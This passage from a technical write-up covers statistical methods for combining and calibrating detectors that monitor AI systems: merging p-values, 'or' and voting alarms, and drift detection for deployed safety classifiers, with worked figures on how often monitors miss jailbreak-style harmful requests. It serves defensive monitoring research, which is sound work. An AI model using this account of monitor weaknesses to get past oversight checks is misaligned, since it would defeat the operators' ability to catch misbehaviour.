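If a detector's scores are non-negative, the operator can compute an e-value directly by dividing the new score by the average of all n + 1 scores, including the new one. Dividing all n + 1 scores by their average gives values with a mean of exactly 1, so by exchangeability the e-value of a new benign item has an expected value of 1. Operators can average such e-values across layers even when the layers share calibration data. The dropout score would be a poor choice, however, because 30 neurons are a tiny share of a layer, so all the scores are close to 1.

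Operators can also convert p-values into e-values with any non-increasing function f(p) whose integral from 0 to 1 is at most 1. For example, f(p) = 1/(2√p) turns p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30 into e-values of 5, 2.5 and 0.91. Their average, 2.8, is also an e-value. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, so the merged p-value is 1/2.8, or 0.36.

### Why averaged p-values need a constant

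The plain average of valid p-values is not always a valid p-value. Suppose that on 10% of benign inputs, two detectors' p-values both lie between 0 and 0.10 and always add up to 0.10, so that one is 0.03 when the other is 0.07. Each p-value can still be uniform over all benign inputs. But the average is 0.05 on that 10% of inputs, so an operator who treats it as a p-value at the 5% level gets a false-alarm rate of 10%.

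Doubling the average corrects this for any number of p-values and any dependence between them. Vovk and Wang trace the result to Rüschendorf and add a corresponding one for the geometric mean, which must be multiplied by e, about 2.72. Both constants follow from averaging e-values.

Fix α and let f(p) = (2/α)(1 − p/α) for p below α and 0 above it. The graph is a triangle of height 2/α and base α, so its area is 1 and each f(p) is an e-value. f(p) is never less than (2/α)(1 − p/α), because that expression is negative when p is above α. If the mean of the p-values is m, the average e-value is therefore at least (2/α)(1 − m/α). When 2m ≤ α, this is at least 1/α, and the average e-value is that large with probability at most α on benign inputs. So 2m is a valid p-value.

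For the geometric mean g, let f(p) = (1/α) ln(α/p) below α and 0 above it. The area under f is again 1. The average e-value is at least (1/α) ln(α/g), which is at least 1/α when g is at most α/e, so e × g is a valid p-value.

In the example, the arithmetic mean is 0.117, which the factor of 2 raises to 0.23, and the geometric mean is 0.049, which the factor e raises to 0.13. The factor e is slightly larger than necessary when there are only a few p-values. Vovk and Wang calculate that 2.52 is enough for three, which lowers the result to 0.12. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that the factor of 2 cannot be reduced for a rule that treats all the p-values alike, even if they are exchangeable.

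### The harmonic mean and the Cauchy combination

The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of 1/p. Small p-values dominate it, because 1/0.01 = 100 while 1/0.30 is only 3.3. In the example, the harmonic mean is 0.023 before any correction. *Cauchy combination test* (Liu and Xie, 2018) proposes a similar rule, which computes cot(πp) for each p-value, averages the results and converts the average back into a p-value. The two rules nearly agree for small p-values, because cot(πp) is then close to 1/(πp). In the example, the Cauchy rule gives 0.024.

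The cotangent of π times a uniform number has a Cauchy distribution. Averaging Cauchy variables that are either independent or identical copies leaves that distribution unchanged, so the rule is exact for both independent and identical p-values. For dependence between these extremes, Liu and Xie's result is an approximation that improves as α approaches zero. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the harmonic mean behaves almost identically to this rule when α is small, if each pair of test statistics is jointly normal after rescaling.

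A test that is exact at both extremes can still be inaccurate in between. In *Fixed-level calibration of the Cauchy combination test*, Ota (2026) studied p-values that all depend on one shared random factor. In simulations with 20,000 and 80,000 p-values, the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test rose above 15%, even though the correlation between any two underlying test statistics was below 0.25. Merging three layers is a much milder case, but no theorem guarantees the nominal rate there either.

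Multiplying the harmonic mean by a constant that grows with K makes it valid under any dependence. For three p-values, Vovk and Wang's formula gives a constant of 2.75, which turns 0.023 into 0.064. (Their table lists 2.50, which is this constant divided by ln 3.) They also offer e × ln K as a simpler, slightly larger constant. Gupta and colleagues list ln K, which is only 1.10 for three layers. Vovk and Wang give ln K as the limiting behaviour for very large K and say that it does not give a valid rule for finite K. With three layers, using ln K allows a false-alarm rate of up to 2.5 times the stated level.

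The correction for the Cauchy rule also grows with K. Chen, Liu and colleagues calculate that at a 1% level, the threshold must be 6.6 times stricter for 50 p-values and 9.1 times stricter for 400 for the rule to hold under any dependence.

### The worked example

| Rule | Merged p-value for 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30 | Valid when |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 0.006 | p-values are independent |
| Harmonic mean, uncorrected | 0.023 | approximately, at small levels, under some kinds of dependence |
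| Cauchy | 0.024 | p-values are independent or identical; otherwise approximately, as for the harmonic mean |
| Simes | 0.03 | p-values are independent or suitably positively dependent |
| Bonferroni | 0.03 | always |
| Harmonic mean × 2.75 | 0.064 | always |
| Geometric mean × e | 0.13 | always |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.23 | always |
| Average e-value, using 1/(2√p) | 0.36 | always |

"Always" means under any dependence between the p-values, provided that each is valid by itself. These rules therefore remain valid when the p-values share calibration data, though their guarantee is still only marginal.

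Fisher's result is so low because the method treats the three layers as independent evidence. The other large differences come from how much weight each rule gives to the least suspicious layer. The Bonferroni result would still be 0.03 if the two larger p-values were both 1. The arithmetic mean comes mostly from the 0.30, and doubling the mean would give 0.20 even if the other two p-values were 0.

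For the three layers of one model, the safe results range from 0.03 to 0.36, and only Bonferroni among the rules marked "always" would raise a 5% alarm. Three p-values of 0.02 would instead give 0.06 under Bonferroni and 0.04 under the doubled mean, so the first example does not make Bonferroni more reliable. The operator has to choose the rule before seeing the p-values, because picking whichever rule gives the lowest result adds another way to raise a false alarm, which none of the guarantees covers.

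### Did the detector apply the constants?

Gupta and colleagues list a constant for each merging rule and write that the merged p-value includes it, but their algorithm as written uses the plain mean. The AUROC is the same for both versions because doubling every merged p-value leaves the ranking unchanged, so the measured false-alarm rates are more informative about which one they ran.

*Polysemantic Dropout* tested alarm thresholds from 0 to 0.5 and averaged the results over five random splits of the in-domain data into calibration and test sets. The false-alarm rate stayed within the threshold at every setting for EYE-LLaMA, but exceeded it at the higher settings for MentaLLaMA. The paper's project page nevertheless describes the false-alarm rates as consistently below the threshold.

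With the factor of 2, an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 requires a mean p-value of at most 0.25. If the three p-values were uniform, the false-alarm rate on in-domain inputs would be 25% if they were identical and 7% if they were independent. It could not exceed 50% under any dependence between valid p-values. Without the factor, the rate at that threshold is already 50% in both cases, so a small disturbance could push it above 50%. The MentaLLaMA result therefore suggests that the experiments used the plain mean, although invalid p-values at individual layers could also explain it.

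Gupta and colleagues attribute the excess false alarms to calibration data that do not represent the training distribution well enough. But random splitting makes the calibration and test inputs exchangeable, so a valid rule's false-alarm rate should on average stay within the chosen level, even if both sets differ from the training data.

Skipping layers where the answer doesn't change is another possible cause. Suppose each in-domain answer changes at only one of the three layers, with a third of the answers changing at each. Suppose also that the calibration sets keep unchanged answers as the least suspicious items. Each layer then gives a p-value of 0.05 or less to a different 5% of inputs. After skipping, 15% of inputs have a p-value of 0.05 or less as their only p-value. The detector could avoid this by giving unchanged answers the lowest possible score, and hence a p-value of 1, and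 keeping those layers in the average.

At strict thresholds, the plain mean may do little harm in practice. At 5%, its false-alarm rate is 0.06% for three independent p-values and 5% for identical ones. The worst case is still 10%, so an operator who wants to state a rate in advance needs to double the mean. Gupta and colleagues also describe the merged p-value as uniformly distributed, which is wrong for the doubled mean, since doubling the mean of three identical p-values gives a value between 0 and 2. A p-value can be valid without being uniform, because it only has to be small no more often than a uniform one would be.

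### One strong signal or several weak ones

Suppose an operator has ten detectors. In one session, a single detector gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other nine give 0.5. In another session, all ten give 0.04.

| Rule | One at 0.0001, nine at 0.5 | Ten at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| Cauchy | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Harmonic mean × 4.56 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| Fisher | 0.06 | 0.0000015 |
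| Geometric mean × e | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Arithmetic mean × 2 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

Bonferroni works better for the first session, and the averages for the second. Fisher's method combines weak signals very well if they are independent. If the ten detectors are near-copies of one another, the combined p-value for the second session should be about 0.04, and Fisher's result is more than 25,000 times too small.

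Vovk and Wang reached a similar rule of thumb through simulations. They merged tests of whether a population's mean was zero, varying how much the tests' samples overlapped and correlated. Bonferroni detected the most when the tests were nearly independent, while the arithmetic and geometric means did better when the tests were very similar. The geometric mean performed well in most settings, and the corrected harmonic mean almost always did poorly. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) is less favourable to the doubled arithmetic mean, which it calls often weaker than Bonferroni unless the p-values are very highly correlated.

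The Cauchy rule does well in both sessions, which explains much of its popularity. It has no penalty for identical p-values, whereas Bonferroni's penalty grows in proportion to their number (*Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence*, 2025). In *MATCH* (2026), which merged p-values from repeated runs of a test, the Cauchy rule had the highest power, followed by Bonferroni and the harmonic mean. However, an operator who uses the Cauchy rule gives up a guarantee under arbitrary dependence.

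For monitors of AI systems, the best way to merge p-values depends on whether the detectors measure the same thing. If one detects data theft, another sabotage and a third jailbreaks, a real case may trigger only one of them, so Bonferroni is the better choice. P-values from three layers that reflect the same kind of fragility are closer to repeated noisy measurements, which may be why the arithmetic mean had the highest AUROC in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

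That advantage may not last at strict levels. With three layers and α = 0.01, the doubled mean raises an alarm only if the three p-values add up to at most 0.015, so a single p-value of 0.02 prevents an alarm. Gupta and colleagues' lowest non-zero threshold was 5%, so their false-alarm curves do not cover such levels.

Merging also requires more calibration data, because the number of calibration items limits how small a conformal p-value can be. At α = 0.001, one detector needs at least 999 benign items. Three detectors need 1,999 under the doubled mean, 2,718 under the geometric mean with factor e, and 2,999 under Bonferroni. At these sizes, the averages reach α only if all three layers give their lowest possible p-value, while Bonferroni needs only one layer to do so. An operator who can run every detector on the same benign items can avoid these multiplying factors by calibrating the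 combined score directly.

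## Alarm when any detector fires: a five-signal monitor of model degradation

Many monitoring systems raise an alarm as soon as any detector crosses its own threshold. This "or" rule is easy to build, but each additional detector adds its own false alarms. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, used the rule to monitor a language model for damage during training. The monitor detected every damaged run but also raised a false alarm on every healthy one.

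### Ten tests on five signals

A model can lose abilities when its developer trains it further on new data. Wang looked for early signs of this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, by measuring its hidden states on the same 256 passages every ten training steps. All five signals describe how the hidden states spread over the model's 1,024 dimensions. One, RankMe, is roughly the number of dimensions the model uses. Another is the average similarity between the vectors for different tokens.

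When Wang trained the model repeatedly on the same eight examples, its prediction loss on unseen text ended 75% higher than in a healthy run, yet RankMe rose. Researchers usually take a falling rank as a sign of damage, so a monitor that checked only for falls would have rated the worst model as the healthiest. Wang therefore tested each of the five signals for both a rise and a fall, for ten tests in total.

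Each test uses a method called CUSUM, which keeps a running total. At every measurement, the test adds the number of standard deviations by which the signal is above its healthy average (or below it, for the other direction), subtracts 0.5, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. A small but lasting shift therefore builds up into a large total. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as any of the ten totals crosses its threshold.

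Wang trained three copies of the model with different random seeds for 300 steps, then continued each copy in four ways for 600 steps. One continuation was healthy. The other three each used a learning rate 15 times too high, the eight repeated examples, or a switch to maths problems at eight times the normal learning rate. To test the monitor on one seed, Wang took the averages, standard deviations and thresholds from the healthy continuations of the other two.

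The monitor raised an alarm within 60 steps in all nine damaged continuations. A simple check on the loss was at least as fast in eight of the nine and never gave a false alarm. The monitor gave a false alarm in each of the three healthy continuations, after 60, 460 and 450 steps.

### Why every healthy run raised an alarm

Wang reports separate results for three of the ten tests: RankMe rising, RankMe falling and token similarity falling. Each gave a false alarm on a different one of the three healthy runs. Each test alone had a false-alarm rate of one in three, but combining the three with "or" raised the rate to three in three, the worst case for an "or" rule.

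With only three runs, a rate of one in three per test is almost inevitable, because one run has to be the most extreme on each test. When that run is left out, it exceeds a threshold set using only the other two.

The healthy runs also differed from the start. RankMe was about 1.2 higher in one run than in the other two, which is 2.4 times the within-run standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from 2.4 leaves about 1.9, which is added to the total at every measurement. The thresholds were between 12 and 20, and a total growing at that rate passes 12 at the seventh measurement even though nothing is wrong with the model, which fits the false alarm at step 60.

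Each run supplied 60 measurements, but they all shared that run's offset, so the calibration set effectively contained two independent units rather than 120. Wang later measured each signal relative to its value at the point where the continuations split, which removed one of the three false alarms.

### The effects of pooling and of scarce calibration data

Wang also ran a synthetic check with 12 independent signals and two calibration series. Thresholds that produced no false alarms on either series had false-alarm rates on new data of 4% to 58% for individual signals and 98.5% for the 12 signals together.

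The rank argument gives figures close to these. If the threshold is the higher of two calibration maxima, a new healthy series exceeds it with probability 1/3, the chance that its maximum is the highest of the three. Twelve independent signals all stay below their thresholds with probability (2/3)¹² ≈ 0.8%, so at least one gives a false alarm 99.2% of the time. Repeating the calculation with 99 calibration series shows how much each problem contributes.

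| Calibration series | False-alarm rate, one signal | False-alarm rate, any of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 99% |

One well-calibrated signal has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Pooling 12 such signals raises the rate to 11%, while calibrating the single signal on only two series raises it to 33%. The lack of calibration data therefore raises the rate more than pooling does here, but either alone would make the monitor's stated rate wrong.

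Realised rates vary widely between signals partly because there are only two series. Among 12 signals, the lowest rate should average 4% and the highest 75%, so a range of 4% to 58% is unsurprising.

Wang aimed for a pooled rate of 5% for the real monitor, which leaves 0.5% for each of the ten tests. A conformal threshold at that level requires at least 199 healthy runs. Those runs would take two to three days on a single GPU at the training speeds Wang reports, which is manageable for a model this small but would be very expensive for a large one.

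### "Or" rules with more calibration data

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-failure monitor with two branches. The detector branch judges the current camera image, and the predictor branch forecasts what the robot's next actions will lead to. Liu and colleagues calibrated each branch at the same level α on successful runs, and the monitor raises an alarm if either branch does. If each branch keeps to α, the monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 2α, by the same bound as for repeated checks. Liu and colleagues don't claim even this bound for their system, because they set the thresholds at plain empirical quantiles, without the conformal correction for a finite sample.

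The table gives their results for one robot-control model, OpenVLA, at α = 15%.

| Rule | False alarms on 75 successful runs | Detections on 75 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 14 | 45 |
| Predictor alone | 13 | 58 |
| Either ("or") | 21 | 62 |
| Both ("and") | 6 | 41 |

The "or" rule had a false-alarm rate of 28%, close to the 30% limit. Compared with the predictor alone, it caught four more failures but raised eight more false alarms. It did better with a second control model, π₀, catching 51 of 60 failures, four more than the better branch alone, with three false alarms on 90 successful runs. The "or" rule also tends to raise alarms earlier, because it fires as soon as one branch does.

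A test of whether a second detector helps must compare the pair with a single detector at the same false-alarm rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) makes this comparison for seven safety monitors, using 344 harmful requests that a language model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. With each monitor set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts, the best single monitor missed 153 of the harmful requests. The best pair, which flagged a prompt when either monitor did, missed 108. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and the best single monitor missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to match that rate.

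Most of the pair's apparent advantage therefore came from flagging more prompts. When Karne tightened the thresholds so that each pair flagged 1% in total, no "or" pair beat the best single monitor. At that rate, all seven monitors together missed 184 requests, because the weaker monitors used up part of the allowance for false alarms and caught little that the best one had missed.

Adding a poor detector can do more damage if nobody adjusts the thresholds. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), a comparison of scanners for malicious software packages, reports that adding a second scanner and raising an alarm when either one fired produced 665 more correct detections and 6,015 more false ones. The share of alarms that were real fell from 97% to 50%.

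### Requiring two detectors to agree

A voting rule raises an alarm only when several detectors fire. *VSCOUT* (Martinez, 2026) uses one to find abnormal records in past industrial process data. It flags a record only when at least two of four indicators fire: a lasting change in the data, a flag from any of several standard outlier detectors, an unusual position in a compressed representation of the data, and a large error when a neural network reconstructs the record from that representation.

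Four indicators form six pairs. If the indicators are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of α, both members of a given pair fire with probability α², so the pooled rate is about 6α². Under this approximation, a pooled rate of 5% corresponds to a rate of 9.1% for each indicator.

The formula can fail badly when the indicators are dependent. If all four always fired together, the pooled rate would be 9.1% instead of 5%. Under the worst dependence it would be 2α, or 18%, by the counting argument for voting rules in the previous section. To guarantee 5% under any dependence, an operator has to run each indicator at 2.5%.

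Martinez warns that the last two indicators tend to fire together and recommends checking the pooled rate on normal data. In simulations without outliers, the average false-positive rate was 4.18%, whereas four independent indicators at 5% each would give about 1.5%. Correlation may explain part of the difference, but the second indicator fires if any of its detectors does, so its rate was probably well above 5%.

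When detectors vote, the false-alarm rate depends strongly on how correlated their scores are. Suppose two detectors have normally distributed scores and a false-alarm rate of 10% each, and an alarm requires both to fire. The combined false-alarm rate is 1% if the scores are independent and 5.6% if their correlation is 0.8. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), raising an alarm when any monitor fires ("or") helps when monitors miss different cases, and requiring all of them to fire ("and") helps when they give false alarms on different items.

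### Calibrating one combined score

An operator can avoid these calculations by combining the detectors' outputs into one score and then calibrating that score. Any combining rule works if the operator fixes it in advance and calibrates on fresh benign data.

Suppose K detectors give each item a list of outputs (x₁, ..., x_K), and a fixed rule g turns each list into one score. The operator computes this score for n benign calibration items and for the new item, then computes the new item's conformal p-value. If the n + 1 items are exchangeable, their scores are too, because every item goes through the same detectors and the same g. By the rank argument, the false-alarm rate is then at most α.

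The proof holds for any relationship between x₁ and x₂ within one item, so the detectors may be independent or near-copies of each other. If two detectors tend to give false alarms together, they also do so on the calibration items, and the threshold already reflects this. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applies the same principle in particle physics, where calibration uses only the final score and therefore works for any detector.

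The "or" and voting rules are special cases. Once the detectors are on a common scale, at least one score is above the threshold exactly when the highest score is, so an operator can use the highest score as g and calibrate it. For a two-of-four vote, g is the second-highest score. Liu and colleagues' two branches could share one threshold calibrated this way, with a pooled rate of at most 15% instead of 30%.

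For Wang's monitor, g could be the highest value that any of the ten running totals reaches during a run. Each healthy run would then give one number, and a false-alarm rate of 5% would need 19 healthy calibration runs instead of 199. The operator would need additional healthy runs to set the averages and standard deviations. Wang took these from the same two runs as the thresholds. This makes the calibration runs look more normal than a new run, because they lie close to averages computed from their own data.

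### Learning the combination from data

An operator with labelled examples may want to learn g, for instance by fitting weights that separate misbehaviour from benign sessions. The operator must not use the calibration items for this, because g would adapt to them and not to the new item, which would break exchangeability. The same reason rules out using them to train a monitor.

Choosing among a few fixed rules causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an operator has 99 benign calibration sessions and ten equally good combining rules whose scores are independent. Each rule's threshold is its highest calibration score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1% on average. The operator then picks the rule that catches the most known misbehaviour. Because the rules are equally good, this is the rule whose threshold is lowest by chance, and its false-alarm rate averages 2.9%. With 9,999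 calibration sessions, the thresholds vary much less, and the same choice raises the rate from 1% to only about 1.2%.

The remedy is to split the data, using one part to learn or choose g and another to calibrate it. *Weighted Aggregation of Conformity Scores for Classification* (2024) compares several ways of splitting data when learning weights for combined scores, and finds that using the same data to learn the weights and to calibrate requires stronger assumptions. The rule may still treat items differently, for example by using one detector for code and another for conversation. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) allows the choice of predictor to depend on the new item, but requires that choice to be independent of the calibration data given that item.

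### How much power a second detector adds

Suppose two detectors' scores on benign sessions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and misbehaviour raises both means by 1.5. The operator has plenty of calibration data and wants a pooled false-alarm rate of 1%.

A single detector has a threshold of 2.33, which is 0.83 above the mean for misbehaviour, so it catches 20% of bad sessions. When either of two detectors can raise the alarm, the Bonferroni rule gives each a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a threshold of 2.58. Each then catches 14% of bad sessions, and if they are independent, at least one fires in 26%.

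Adding the two scores works better. Misbehaviour raises the sum by 3, while the standard deviation grows only from 1 to √2 = 1.41, because independent noise partly cancels. The shift is therefore 2.12 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for each score alone, and the calibrated sum catches 42% of bad sessions. A session that scores 2 on both detectors exceeds the sum's threshold of 3.29 but would not raise an alarm under the "or" rule.

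Correlation removes most of this gain. If the scores have correlation ρ, their sum has standard deviation √(2 + 2ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 1.90, the shift is 1.58 standard deviations, and the sum catches 23%. The Bonferroni "or" catches about 20%, no more than one detector alone. This is because the second detector mostly repeats the first, and each has a stricter threshold.

The sum is also a poor choice when only one detector responds to the misbehaviour. The last row of the table shows a case where that detector's mean rises by 3 and the other's does not change.

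| Effect of misbehaviour | Best single detector | Bonferroni "or" | Calibrated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both means rise by 1.5, scores independent | 20% | 26% | 42% |
| Both means rise by 1.5, correlation 0.8 | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| One mean rises by 3, scores independent | 75% | 67% | 42% |

The operator usually doesn't know in advance which detector will respond, so 75% isn't achievable in practice, and the "or" rule's 67% is a good result.

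AI monitors often share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors correlate between language models that judge pairs of answers. The average correlation between two judges was 0.21 among ten judges built from open-weight models and 0.56 among three more accurate judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so using models from different companies did not make the errors independent. These correlations are between right-or-wrong verdicts rather than suspicion scores, so they can't be used directly in the calculation above. They do suggest that an operator who combines several strong language-model monitors should expect a smaller gain than independent detectors would give.

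Of the 21 pairs of Karne's monitors, 15 also missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would. Averaging the ranks of two monitors' scores, with the threshold again set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, beat the best single monitor for only one pair. That pair missed 133 requests, while the best single monitor missed 153. Every pair that included Llama Guard 3, the weakest of the seven, did worse with averaged ranks than with "or", because the average gave the weak monitor as much weight as the stronger one.

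## Safety classifiers under changing traffic

Calibrating one combined score solves the pooling problem only while new benign sessions resemble the calibration set. On a live service, they resemble it less over time as new users arrive, existing users find new tasks for the system, and the developer updates the model. Any of these changes can shift the scores of benign sessions, which changes the false-alarm rate because the threshold was set using the old scores.

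Suppose a monitor flags 1% of benign English sessions, and nearly all of its calibration data are in English. The service then opens in another country, where 8% of benign sessions score above the same threshold. Once these sessions make up a tenth of benign traffic, the false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. On a million benign sessions, the operator gets 17,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and cannot tell from the count whether misbehaviour has increased. Drift can also lower scores. The monitor then misses more misbehaviour, and the operator may mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

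Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply a general bound on the damage to anomaly detection. For an ordinary conformal threshold it reads

P(false alarm) ≤ α + (d₁ + ... + dₙ)/(n + 1),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the scores would change if the new score and the i-th calibration score swapped places. (The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) Under exchangeability every dᵢ is 0. If half of them are 0 and the other half are 0.04, a stated rate of 1% could really be as high as 3%. Nobody knows these distances in practice, so an operator cannot use the bound to correct the threshold.

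The classifier's confidence does not warn of failure either. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested safety classifiers that work from embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent text. The classifiers failed once the embeddings had drifted by 1% to 2%, and their confidence no longer indicated whether they were correct.

### Comparing recent scores with old ones

An operator without labels can still monitor the distribution of scores. Leong (2026) tested this on four safety classifiers in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, and Leong fine-tuned both on the same safety data. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

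The detector compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores, kept in a sliding window, with a frozen set of reference scores. It computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap at any score between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the gap at 0.2 is 0.30. The detector raises a drift alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold. This alarm applies to the traffic as a whole and is separate from the monitor's alarms on single sessions.

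Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five new kinds: harmful prompts paraphrased by GPT-4o, prompts in Singlish (an English-based creole spoken in Singapore), harmful passages inside long harmless texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with an optimised string of tokens at the end. Testing four classifiers on these five shifts, with two window sizes and 20 random seeds, gave 800 test cells.

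Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the switch and a paired stream without a shift raised no alarm. That happened in 694 of the 800 cells (86.8%). All 800 shifted streams eventually raised an alarm, so the other 106 cells failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts. In 68 of them the alarm came before the switch, and in 45 the unshifted stream raised an alarm, with seven cells in both groups.

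With a window of 100, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts, and by then about 40 of the 100 scores came from the new prompts. With a window of 200, the mean delay was 45.6 prompts. The table gives mean delays over both windows.

| Classifier | Paraphrase | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
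| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Paraphrases were quick to detect from DeBERTa's scores but slow to detect from the two large models' scores, and the reverse was true for optimised suffixes. An operator therefore can't assume that a detection delay measured on one classifier applies to another.

The drift detector's false-alarm rate on unshifted streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. To set each threshold, Leong took the highest KS value from each of 50 benign streams and used the 97th percentile of those values, which lies between the second- and third-highest. If the streams were independent, the Beta calculation for a single calibration set would give an average false-alarm rate of about 5%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Much of the difference between classifiers could therefore be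 due to chance in setting the thresholds, which Leong mentions but did not test.

### Limits of the test streams

Before the switch every prompt was benign, and afterwards most were harmful. If the classifier correctly gives harmful prompts high scores, its score distribution shifts as soon as the traffic changes, so the detector can raise an alarm while the classifier is working perfectly. The 86.8% detection rate applies to this constructed change and does not measure how often the detector flags a drop in the classifier's accuracy, or a rise in benign scores that increases the false-alarm rate.

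Some of the new prompts also did not match their labels. Leong's software cut off every text after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long examples. About 14% to 20% of the paraphrases Leong reviewed were actually refusals by the paraphrasing model. The public jailbreaks were meant to represent change over time, but nothing shows that they were newer than the classifiers' training data.

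In real traffic, the new material would usually be a small share of the total. Leong simulated streams with a constant share of shifted scores and measured how large that share had to be for a detector to catch 80% of the streams. The KS detector needed a 20% share. CUSUM, the running total Wang used to monitor model training, needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to detect the shift. Misbehaviour in 20 sessions per million is far too rare for either detector to catch, so a drift detector can't replace alarms on single sessions.

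Leong also tested DeBERTa alone on a benign mixture of 3,768 prompts, which combined ordinary safety-test prompts with assistant conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats. With thresholds from the original, uniform data, the KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. Creative writing caused most of the problem, even though Leong had removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5. The remaining prompts still had a distribution different enough to raise alarms. On a live service, each of the removed prompts could also be a false alarm.

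### Conformal test martingales

Leong's thresholds come from simulated streams of a fixed length, and the chance of a false drift alarm grows if the detector runs longer than that. A conformal test martingale limits that chance over the whole life of a service. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposed using these martingales to decide when a model needs retraining.

The method first converts each new score into a p-value by ranking it among all the scores so far, including the calibration scores. A random number breaks ties and makes the p-value exactly uniform. If all the items are exchangeable, the p-values are also independent, because a new score's rank is statistically independent of the order in which the earlier scores arrived. If drift raises the scores, small p-values become too common.

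A gambler with a capital of 1 then bets against uniformity. Before each p-value appears, the gambler chooses a stake η between −2 and 2, using only earlier p-values. The capital is then multiplied by

1 + η(0.5 − p).

Each p-value p multiplies the capital by 1 + η(0.5 − p), so a positive η increases the capital when p is below 0.5, and a negative η increases it when p is above 0.5. Uniform p-values average 0.5, so this factor averages 1 and the game is fair. With η = 1 and p-values of 0.10, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.60, the capital goes from 1 to 1.40, 1.54, 2.23 and then 2.01.

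The drift alarm sounds when the gambler's capital reaches 1/α. If the traffic is exchangeable, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is at most α by Ville's inequality, however long the stream runs. E-valuator applies the same rule to a single output, whereas here the gambler bets against the claim that the traffic has not changed.

Suppose drift leaves the p-values evenly spread between 0 and 0.6. With η = 1, the capital typically grows by 19% per session and reaches 100 after about 27 sessions. Without drift, the bet is fair and the average capital stays at 1, but a few lucky runs hold that average up while the capital typically shrinks by 4% per session. After 1,000 sessions without drift, the capital would be about 10⁻²⁰, and the same drift would then take about 290 sessions to detect.

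Skipping bets when there is little reason to make them reduces these losses. Another remedy is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect starts a new gambler with capital 1 at every step and raises an alarm when the gamblers' total capital reaches a limit c. Each gambler's capital averages 1 in a fair game, so the expected total equals the number of gamblers who have started. Because the total is at least c at the alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least c steps. This guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually occur, but gains from late drift no longer have to make up for old losses.

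Betting tests can be slower than the KS detector to find drift. Leong gave the KS detector and a related betting test the same 500 reference scores, and their mean delays were 27.5 and 35.7 prompts, respectively. Leong also ran up to 50 conformal martingales side by side, starting a new one at each prompt. This method raised an alarm on at most 1% of unshifted streams, without separate tuning for each classifier. But when shifted prompts made up 20% of Llama Guard's traffic, it detected the shift in only 13% of streams, compared with 97% for the KS detector.

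An operator also wants to know whether a shift is harmful, but the martingale tests only exchangeability, which fails after any change, including harmless ones. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), by Podkopaev and Ramdas, shows that conformal martingales do not in general separate harmful shifts from benign ones, and can miss harmful ones. If the shift has already happened when monitoring starts, all the scores come from the new distribution, so they are exchangeable with each other and the capital never grows. Even when the shift came early in deployment, only a small fraction of the martingales detected a shift that reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

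### Weighting the calibration data

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, adjusts the calibration set to the new traffic. Each calibration item gets a weight equal to the density ratio, which is how common items like it are now divided by how common they were when the operator collected the set. The p-value becomes a weighted share:

p = (weight of calibration items scoring at least as high + weight of the new item) / (weight of all n + 1 items).

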